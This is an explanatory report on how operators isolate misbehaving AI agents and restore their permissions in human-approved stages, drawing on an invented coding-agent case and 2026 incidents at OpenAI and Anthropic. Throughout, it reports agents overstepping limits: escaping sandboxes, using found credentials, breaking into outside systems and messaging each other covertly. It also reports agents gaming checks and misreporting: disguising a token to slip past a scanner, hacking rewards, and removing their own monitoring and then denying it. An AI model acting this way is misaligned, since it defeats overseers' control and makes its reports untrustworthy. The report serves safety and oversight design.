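# Human review as the gate for restoring an isolated AI agent step by step

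## What does it mean to isolate an AI agent and restore it in steps?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's internal systems, with little supervision of individual actions. When an agent does something its operator did not authorise, the operator can isolate it by taking away the tools, network access and passwords it uses. Gated restoration means giving these back in stages, with a person deciding at each stage whether the agent may move to the next.

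Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, and an engineer asks it to repair a failing test in the billing code. The agent finds an access token in an old configuration file, uses it to log in to the live customer database, and changes a setting there so that the test passes, though nobody asked it to touch the database. The operator cuts off the agent's access that evening. By morning, forty half-finished tasks are waiting and two teams want the agent back. The operator has to decide whether to restore some access first, perhaps permission to read the code, or to restore nothing until somebody can explain what happened with the token.

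The example is invented, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a similar real case. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database because its configuration gave it write access to live systems during development work. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and then Anthropic halted some of their training in 2026 after agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Most of what outsiders know about those pauses and restarts comes from the companies themselves.

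### Permissions and model ability

Isolating an agent means removing all or almost all of its permissions after a known or suspected fault. A permission is anything the operator lets the agent do or reach. Isolation doesn't change model ability, which is what the underlying model could do if nothing restricted it. Once isolated, the coding agent in the example can still recognise an access token and work out what it gives access to.

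Companies treat ability and permission separately with their human staff. An employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, base a governance scheme for ExxonMobil on this comparison, with one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. An agent's permission level can be at or below its ability level, but not above it. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate its ability at level four but run it at level three, where a person approves its consequential actions, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. They could lower it to level two, where it only recommends actions, and raise it again later without reassessing its ability. The scheme is based on experience at a single company, and the paper doesn't measure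 whether it prevents harm.

How well an agent is isolated depends on both the barrier and the agent's ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in), found one, and published the results on GitHub, a public code site. Earlier models had hit the same barrier and given up. So a barrier that contained last year's agent may not contain this year's.

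An agent's permissions can also vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes which tools an agent has from how far it works without its user. An agent with only a calculator can run unwatched all day, while one with a browser and a code editor may have to stop and ask its user at every step. An operator restoring an agent needs a finer division, and at least eight permissions can be restored separately.

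| Permission | What it lets the coding agent do | Why an operator might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open code, logs and documents | Files may contain secrets, as the one with the token did |
| Writing | Change files, or propose changes for a person to accept | A change to the agent's own settings can widen its other permissions |
| Running code | Execute tests and scripts | Code can do whatever its environment leaves open |
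| Network access | Reach internal systems or the open internet | Mistakes can land on other people's systems |
| Credentials | Act with the rights of a user or a service | A single token can open many systems |
| Length of unsupervised work | Continue for minutes, hours or days before a person looks | Small, acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one |
| Number of copies | Run as one session or as hundreds | Every copy can repeat the same fault |
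| Contact with other agents | Exchange messages, files and tasks | A restricted agent may get something done through an unrestricted one |

Working systems already make many of these distinctions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job, and before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud servers, lets one agent observe live systems automatically but change them only with approval. The design forbids deletion on those systems altogether. For agents that misuse their tools, government advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre includes a partial form of isolation, which is to switch them to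 read-only tools and replace their credentials.

Large developers have also restored permissions step by step. After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI first brought back a restricted way of running code and then went through its workloads one at a time, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI resumed training in October after a second pause, it withheld internet access from its most advanced models.

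Contact with other agents may be the hardest of the eight to withhold completely. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report on the October restart, describes tests in which OpenAI asked agents to break out of their separate environments. One agent wrote data to shared hardware and then stopped, and another read a message from the resulting changes in response time. The researchers had supplied technical information and, in most of these tests, pointed the agents towards a channel, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent would find unprompted. But it does mean the operator needs to test whether an isolated agent really has no contact with others. OpenAI also concedes in the report that it cannot disconnect its infrastructure entirely, because running and supervising the experiments requires some outside connections.

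### Contain, diagnose, repair, restore

After a fault, the operator contains the agent, finds out what happened, repairs the cause and then restores permissions. In practice these steps overlap, and the operator may restore some permissions while engineers are still repairing the controls around others.

In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to contain an agent in a set order. They should first save its memory, open sessions and pending operations, then revoke its credentials, then warn every system that depends on it. AWS lists stopping the program alone as a mistake, since anyone can restart it with the same identity and permissions. Containment also doesn't stop actions already under way. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) has a stop control that ends the agent's turn, but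 an injection that the instrument has already begun will run to its end.

Diagnosis has to establish whether the agent got past a barrier or had none in its way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. In the invented case, the token worked and no rule blocked it, so part of the repair is to remove a password from a file. If the agent had broken out of a sandbox to reach the database, the same damage would have a different cause and take longer to repair. Microsoft's guidance on incident response adds that fixes are harder to confirm in AI than in ordinary software. An engineer who patches ordinary software can rerun the same input to check that the fault is gone, but a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so one clean rerun proves little.

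Repair may mean tighter settings, a new monitor or further training of the model. Human review comes after repair, during restoration. Each step of restoration is one defined increase in permissions, such as "may run tests for an hour at a time, without a network". Before each step there is a gate, where a person approves the step, refuses it or asks for more evidence. Choosing and ordering the steps is a separate design problem.

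*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, says that reducing an agent's autonomy requires no authorisation, but a human must authorise each increase, and the agent never sets its own level. AWS's guidance similarly recommends that software isolate a suspect agent within minutes, because waiting for a person could leave it running for hours, and that more than one person authorise its return. Isolating an agent needlessly wastes some working time, while restoring one wrongly can lead to the loss of a second database. *Making Agents More Consistent* also calls the arrangement a bet, since it moves people from catching errors to authorising changes, and research on complacent operators shows that the bet can fail.

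### Two decisions that resemble the gate

Most people who use agents have seen a different kind of approval, a prompt asking whether the agent may run a command or send a file. Wang and colleagues found this kind in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual mechanism. Rules sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The rules block clearly dangerous actions, allow clearly safe ones, and send the rest to a person.

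In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval covers one exact call with its exact arguments and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it. The reviewer at a restoration gate instead approves a class of future actions, possibly thousands, that nobody has seen yet. To decide, the reviewer needs a record of the agent's conduct, because seeing the next command would help little.

Single-action approval has two known weaknesses, and a restoration that relied on it alone would have both. The first is that people tire of it. One coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and Wang and colleagues compare the result to browser security warnings, which users clicked through more than 90 per cent of the time in research they cite. The second is in how products implement it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found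 that they tended towards extremes. Under one permission setting, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for consent to every action, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no such settings for the browser.

The other weakness is that harmless-looking actions can be harmful in combination. OpenAI reports that a security scanner blocked its long-running model from using a login token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole token. A person reviewing one action at a time could easily have approved each of these.

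The two kinds of decision can be combined. For example, "may write files, with approval for each write" is a good early step. Some approvals fall between the two kinds. The laboratory agent's owner approves a whole campaign of experiments once, fixing the objective, the method, the candidate samples and the budget, and the agent then works alone within those limits. This approval is close to a gate in scope, but it covers a task with a natural end and does not follow a fault.

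First deployment is a closer comparison. Developers often release a model in stages. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a small group of internal testers using it before a larger public does, with an evaluation in between. Restoring an agent in steps follows the same pattern and faces the same objection. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. However, the person deciding on a restoration is in a different situation from the person deciding on a first deployment.

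Unlike a reviewer at a first deployment, a reviewer after a fault already knows one way the agent can go wrong. The failure can become a test that any repaired agent must pass, but it can also narrow the reviewer's attention to that failure. It also casts doubt on the earlier evidence. OpenAI says that its existing tests before deployment had not captured the behaviour that led it to pause its long-running model, so passing those tests again would not have shown that the behaviour was fixed.

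An example with invented numbers shows how much one violation (an action outside what the agent was authorised to do) should change a reasonable operator's estimate of an agent. Suppose the operator thought it 5 per cent likely that the coding agent was careless, overstepping in one task out of 100, and 95 per cent likely that it was careful, overstepping in one out of 10,000. A careless agent is a hundred times more likely to commit a violation on a given task, so a single violation raises the estimate that the agent is careless from 5 per cent to about 84. If nothing about the agent changes, it takes about 460 clean tasks in a row to bring the estimate back to 5 per cent, because a careless agent is almost as likely as a careful one to complete any given task cleanly. A convincing repair reduces the number of clean tasks needed, but time in isolation does not, because an agent that cannot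 act cannot show that it behaves well. This is the main argument for returning some permissions before the operator feels sure.

Few people depend on an agent before its first release, but after a fault, users are waiting with half-finished work and a business relies on the service. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The reviewer faces pressure to restore the agent when there is the least evidence to judge it by.

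### The alternatives to a gated return

An operator can instead restore everything at once, and sometimes should. If the alarm was false, or the fault lay wholly in a setting that somebody has since corrected, restoring in steps wastes time. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions works this way on a small scale. It pauses the session for the user to review, and the work continues if the monitor was wrong. But it is hard to know early on that the alarm was false or that the setting was the only problem.

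Automatic restoration, after a fixed time or a passed test, is fast, consistent and cheap enough to use for thousands of agents, which no team of reviewers could follow one by one. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence for it, describing a system that handles incidents without human involvement. After each use of a tool, the agent checks written rules, such as whether a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder. If it finds such a file, the agent deletes that copy, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. Across coding, robotic and computer-use agents, the system detected over 90 per cent of incidents and repaired over 95 per cent.

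Those are good figures for honest mistakes, but the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred. That is a poor arrangement when the agent's reports about itself are in doubt. The agent in tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, for example, removed its own monitoring and then denied it to a programmer. A timer avoids that problem, but only because it uses no evidence at all.

The last possibility is to retire the agent permanently. According to ynet, OpenAI will not resume training a research model that reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service in September 2026. Retirement makes sense when nobody can explain the failure, or when the agent is easy to replace. The software company in the example could have another vendor's agent working by lunchtime, but that agent would need much the same permissions and would find the same token in the configuration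 file unless somebody had removed it.

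## How have AI developers brought agents back after a pause?

The fullest public accounts of restoration cover four cases from 2026, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Only the first concerns an agent in the everyday sense, a model that staff were using to get work done. In the other three, the companies stopped and restarted whole models, workloads (single computing jobs, such as a training run or a test) or training environments (practice tasks with their own tools and scoring rules). The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many such tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The model acts as an agent during this practice because it runs code and uses tools. Agents in training or under test committed the worst violations in these cases.

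The companies wrote nearly all of the record. Outsiders can sometimes learn something by comparing the companies' statements, but they cannot see who took part in the decisions or what the evidence was.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and around May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. The model overstepped more than once, including with the GitHub post and the disguised login token described above, and OpenAI responded by stopping all internal use. OpenAI does not give the date or length of the pause.

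To fix the problems, OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. After finding that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, it trained the model to retain them. It also built the session monitor described earlier, which evaluates an agent's whole trajectory of actions, and gave users a clearer view of what a session had done. It then reran some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place and judged the remaining violations to be minor.

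OpenAI restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. It doesn't explain what "limited" meant. It could have meant fewer users, fewer tools or shorter sessions, which are quite different steps. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the decision, only that "we concluded" access could return.

Several weeks after the return, OpenAI reported in one sentence that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. That assurance depends on OpenAI noticing whatever went wrong, and the reruns had shown that the monitor missed some things. OpenAI had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

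OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at another company. The break-in began during tests that ran without the safeguards described in the account. OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that it had left them off on purpose because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could attack computer systems.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

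The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI restarted its tests once before the break-in, but that restart failed within about a day. It restarted its wider research after the break-in.

In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained administrator's rights over an internal service that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The service broke down on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day responders discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used and limited the requests agents could make to it. OpenAI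 resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, through a flaw the repair had not covered, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

OpenAI contained the agents, made a repair and restored their access in about three days, without a full diagnosis. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the July response did not recognize the significance of this. They repaired a real software fault but did not address the agents' readiness to look for another. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. This small restart is probably the most useful evidence in the record for anyone designing a restoration, because it failed fast enough for investigators to trace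 why.

The second containment was much wider. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test. On 20 July it blocked the test entirely and shut down the container service, which gives each training run or test its own closed computer. It also paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet.

OpenAI did not bring back the model behind most of the break-in, an internal research prototype it never meant to release. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from it. On 29 July staff found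 one more saved version from the same family, little used but still running, and shut it down. An operator that wants to isolate a model has to know where all its copies are, and OpenAI took six days after the reported shutdown to find this one, even with its own engineers and outside investigators on the case.

For the rest of its research, OpenAI restored permissions in stages. It brought the container service back fairly quickly, in the restricted form mentioned earlier. Every workload had to run in a stronger sandbox, and at first none could make outbound connections. OpenAI then considered workloads one at a time, setting conditions on each one's environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations, and it kept the test in which the break-in began switched off.

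OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the hardened systems first. It doesn't say why, but the choice is easy to defend because that work was supposed to produce the evidence for restarting everything else. These workloads still needed the same protection as any others, since research on the safety of a dangerous model usually involves running it.

A second reason for caution arose in early August, while OpenAI was testing Astra, its next major model. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, although agents on another model in the same family had regained administrator's rights over one of OpenAI's own services on 19 July. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous model abilities. A model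 at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required all work on Astra to move to its most secure research environments, and much of that work stopped until it could be moved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the share of RL hardware given to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. Total use barely changed because researchers had found other uses for the machines, so restricting one model mostly moved the work to others. This helps if the other models are safer, but a company that counts only the restricted model's idle hours will overestimate how much agent activity it has prevented.

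On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI has explained the pause in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune added that the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. In September, however, OpenAI cited the pause as an example of acting on its safety commitments after the Hugging Face incident.

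The pause probably had both causes, but they imply different conditions for a restart. OpenAI could reasonably end a pause prompted by the break-in once it had sealed the research environment. But if Astra's abilities prompted the pause, repairing the environment would not remove the cause, and OpenAI could restart only if it judged its safeguards strong enough for such a capable model.

OpenAI held its largest planned RL run back for longer. It first wanted results from smaller training runs and evaluations, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The run was still on hold on 26 August. According to a secondary account, *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, OpenAI restarted a large RL run, evidently this one, on 28 August after adding requirements for training environments. In its posts of 18 and 26 August, OpenAI described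 the kind of evidence it wanted before restarting, but not what results would be enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the run met a standard set beforehand or whether the company simply felt ready.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, six days after the restart, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

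It is unclear who approved these steps. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to reporters about the urgency of the work, but this does not show that he approved a restart. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. The same report lists "approving restoration" among the decisions for which the company still had to clarify responsibility. By then, OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations once, with bad results, and had been restoring workloads for about a month.

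### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

Anthropic interrupted parts of its training twice before its own incidents in the summer of 2026, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

The earlier case involved a model in training. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments that had taught it, and resumed training. A rollback can remove a habit from the model itself, which isolation cannot do. The loss was small because staff noticed early. If they had noticed after three months, they would have had to either keep the habit or discard three months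 of training.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped.

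During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying system and set a common specification for environments, while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use, for faults including broken tasks, wrong settings and scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run. This comes closer to a proper gate than anything else in the four cases, because there was a defined thing to restore and a written specification to judge it against, and faulty environments stayed out by default. Anthropic does not say who issued the certificates, and it admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, which kept flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been.

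An experiment by Anthropic suggests why readmitting a practice task deserves this much care. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in, then tested it in simulated versions of that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Because the training concentrated on flawed environments, the experiment provides little evidence about how much harm a few of them would do among thousands of good ones. It does show that faults in practice tasks can later lead to misconduct in very different settings.

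The April work did not prevent the summer's incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cyber evaluations in an outside company's test environment. The environment was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, which intentionally gave the model internet access. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure their full ability.

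Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, the internal ones. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. Its main fix was a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic built a modified version designed to keep models from learning to evade it. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and searched the transcripts of recent tests for escapes. It found no model that had broken out of its own sandboxes to reach outside systems, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. On 31 August it was still correcting these errors, although the internal evaluations were running again.

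External evaluations resumed under new conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the tests offline by default and to check the configuration before each evaluation. Testers were also to have the model first try to escape under close supervision, with an instruction to stop and report if it succeeded. Finally, Anthropic asked them to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for workarounds. OpenAI's data from the Hugging Face incident supports this last condition. In the test involved, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

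Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. It kept some high-risk environments off until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready. It doesn't explain how it chose between the two requirements.

Anthropic restarted this work before it knew why its models had behaved as they did. Its preliminary view was that the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, and that they had explained away signs that they were on the real internet. It was still investigating both, and was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI went wrong in July by restarting before its diagnosis was complete. The argument for doing so anyway is that evaluations exist to reveal bad behaviour, so a company that stops them until it understands its model may never understand it. Anthropic also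 added a layer meant to stop escapes by any route, whereas OpenAI's early-July repair had mostly closed particular routes. The post was published too soon to show whether that layer held.

Anthropic's public statements about its own need for a pause should also be read with some caution. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. The RL pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by then, so it was probably already under way when Axios published. The two companies' pauses differed in scale, and Anthropic may have had that in mind, but its statement would still have misled readers who relied on it in August.

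### OpenAI's September pause

In September, another research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models.

Reports of OpenAI's pause give dates that are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says OpenAI resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September. Both can be right only if OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping, which would be odd after what happened in July. More likely, the incident also took place on 20 September and one report dropped a digit, though the two accounts alone cannot settle this.

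During the pause, OpenAI tested its research environment by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their sandboxes. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses and errors in how it had set up some of its services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network rules and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so OpenAI's work also led to a fix for many other people's software.

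OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models at the same time, on 1 October. ynet reported that training resumed without internet access and that the research model that had led to the pause stayed off. None of the accounts identifies the person who approved the restart. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, said on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. That week's news reports don't describe how the restarted models had behaved.

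OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity from its monitors. The agents could still have found a route that took real effort to exploit, or an easy one that set off an alarm. This standard may be acceptable for a restart under close monitoring, provided that somebody responds to the alarm in time, but it would be a poor reason to restore the models' internet access.

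The September incident came either 5 or 23 days after the restart of 28 August, depending on which date is right. It shows that the controls OpenAI introduced over the summer had left at least one exploitable error in its research environment. Either OpenAI had reviewed the workload and missed the error, which would call for better reviewers, or it had never reviewed the workload, which would call for a complete list of workloads. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

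The incident doesn't show that the restarted run misbehaved, because the reports attribute it to a research model and don't connect it to that run. It also doesn't show that the restart came too early, since the research model might have found the same error with the large run still on hold. OpenAI did better than before in one respect. It describes the September access as brief and limited, whereas in July its agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them.

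The results of the September testing are stronger evidence against the August restart than the incident is. During the summer pause, OpenAI had tested its environments by attacking them and judged them fit for a large training run. A few weeks later, its agents found several more ways to escape. The later agents may have been more capable, and some of the errors may have been new, but a clean result from one round of testing evidently did not show that few weaknesses remained.

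### The cases side by side

Each company brought back a restricted form of what it had stopped and kept something off, but the repairs differed. For the long-horizon model and in the February rollback, the developer changed the model's behaviour before letting it continue. The restart of 7 July and Anthropic's return to evaluations depended mainly on better barriers. As far as the reports show, OpenAI's restart in October did too. Better barriers are quicker to build and easier to test, but they leave the agent as inclined to look for a way out as before, and in July the repair failed for that reason.

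None of these accounts names an individual who approved a restart. They also don't give a hold period, meaning how long a restored system had to run, or how many actions it had to complete, before it could have more access. The table lists each restart separately because some cases had more than one.

| Restart | Trigger | Main repair | First to return | Still off at the time of the account | What followed |
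|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model (an agent in internal use), by July | Unauthorised actions during internal use | New evaluations, further training, trajectory monitor | Limited internal access | Wider access | No serious circumvention after several weeks, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, cyber evaluations (workloads), 7 July | Agents' takeover of an internal service | Rebuilt service, closure of the known route | Cyber evaluations | The shared credential | New internet access by 8 July, then the Hugging Face break-in |
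| OpenAI, wider research (workloads and training runs), July to August | Hugging Face break-in, then Astra's cyber ability | Stronger sandboxes, network limits, more monitoring | Restricted code execution, then workloads one at a time, with safety work first in line for the hardened systems | The research prototype, the original test, many Astra workloads | Restart of a large run on 28 August, another incident in September |
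| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (a model in training), February | Cheating on rewards | Return to a version saved three days earlier, changed environments | The training run | The discarded three days | Wider problems with environments by spring |
| Anthropic, RL environments, April | Faulty environments, accidental training on the model's reasoning | New specification, repairs, fresh certificates | Environments that met the specification | Unrepaired environments | Some flawed environments still in training |
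| Anthropic, evaluations and higher-risk RL environments, August | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Real-time classifier, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | Cyber evaluations and most RL | Environments awaiting manual review or a better classifier | Investigation of the cause still open on 31 August |
| OpenAI, frontier models (training and internal use), 1 October | A research model's access to the internet | Patches and network limits after attack tests | RL training and internal use together | Internet access for training, the research model | No published account of the models' conduct by 24 October |

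## How is a step-by-step restoration designed?

An operator can write a restoration plan as a set of states the agent can be in, with rules for moving between them. Writing the plan before anything goes wrong settles questions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts leave open, such as how long a restored agent must run before it can have more access.

### States and the moves between them

The agent begins in isolation, with no permissions and nothing running. During diagnosis, investigators run it in a sealed environment to reproduce the fault, without giving it any work for users. Isolation and diagnosis need separate rules because running a faulty agent to study it carries its own risk. The agent then passes through several restricted steps, each with a written list of permissions. In full service it has every permission its job requires, which may be fewer than it had before the fault.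 If an agent is retired instead, the decision is permanent.

The operator moves the agent up one step at a time but can move it down any number of steps. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes similar rules for the software tools that AI agents use to run phone networks. A restricted tool must go through a period of monitored rehabilitation before it regains full trust. A tool may also pass through a limited number of intermediate states before it loses all trust. This gradual demotion suits a tool whose recommendations are slowly getting worse, but an agent that has used somebody else's access token should go straight to isolation.

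The record of the agent's state has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a format for agents to report their condition, with labels much like the states above, including "sandboxed", "quarantined" and "under-review". It lets agents set their own labels, which does little harm on a status display. During a restoration, though, an agent should be able to report that it has a fault but not that the fault is fixed.

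The plan should describe the steps for restoring an agent in as much detail as the steps for restricting it. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposed compliance scheme for AI systems, warns that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection instead of fixing faults. Its restoration process starts in "shadow mode", where a person confirms each consequential action before it takes effect. A supervised trial follows, and then an audit of the original cause and the repair. A system that has lost its authorisation entirely must also be recertified.

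### Down at once, up only with approval

Anyone responsible for the agent, or any automatic monitor, can move it down immediately, but only a person the operator has authorised can move it up.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states a version of this rule in mathematical form. When a user authorises an agent, the grant sets a ceiling $B$, which contains every action the agent could ever take under that grant. If the supervising software proposes a set of permissions $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent receives only those that also lie under the ceiling:

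$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The software can always shrink the active set, but enlarging it requires the evidence that the grant specifies, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Swaps also need evidence. If somebody offers to remove the coding agent's network access in exchange for letting it write to the live database, the operator should treat the swap as a step up, even if the trade looks fair, because the database access is new.

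The fixed routines, or "habits", in *Making Agents More Consistent* show how to move an agent back a step quickly. A routine takes over a defined part of the agent's work, while a slower version that reasons through each task handles the rest. A fixed rule, a drift detector or a person can withdraw the routine at any moment without authorisation, and the work returns to the slower version. Before each promotion, software checks that the slower version still runs and blocks the promotion if it doesn't. An operator restoring an isolated agent can similarly test that the agent can be returned to its current step before approving the next one. The paper measures the routines' consistency and cost in routine work by agents that aren't isolated, so it doesn't show that making demotion easier than promotion prevents harm.

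Weber and Taneja (2026) give a fuller promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*. They group an agent's outputs into windows and count how many in each needed a human correction. To move up, the agent must have a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Enough outputs must also pass an automatic quality score, if the system has one, and a person must authorise the move. The system demotes the agent automatically when the correction rate rises too far. After a demotion, the agent must meet every condition again and obtain a new authorisation.

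This rule needs changes before anyone uses it after a fault. Taken literally, it blocks an agent with a perfect record, since a correction rate of zero cannot fall lower. A rate is also the wrong trigger for serious violations. Weber and Taneja chose a rate so that ordinary mistakes would not constantly move an agent up and down, but a single use of a stolen token is reason enough to act.

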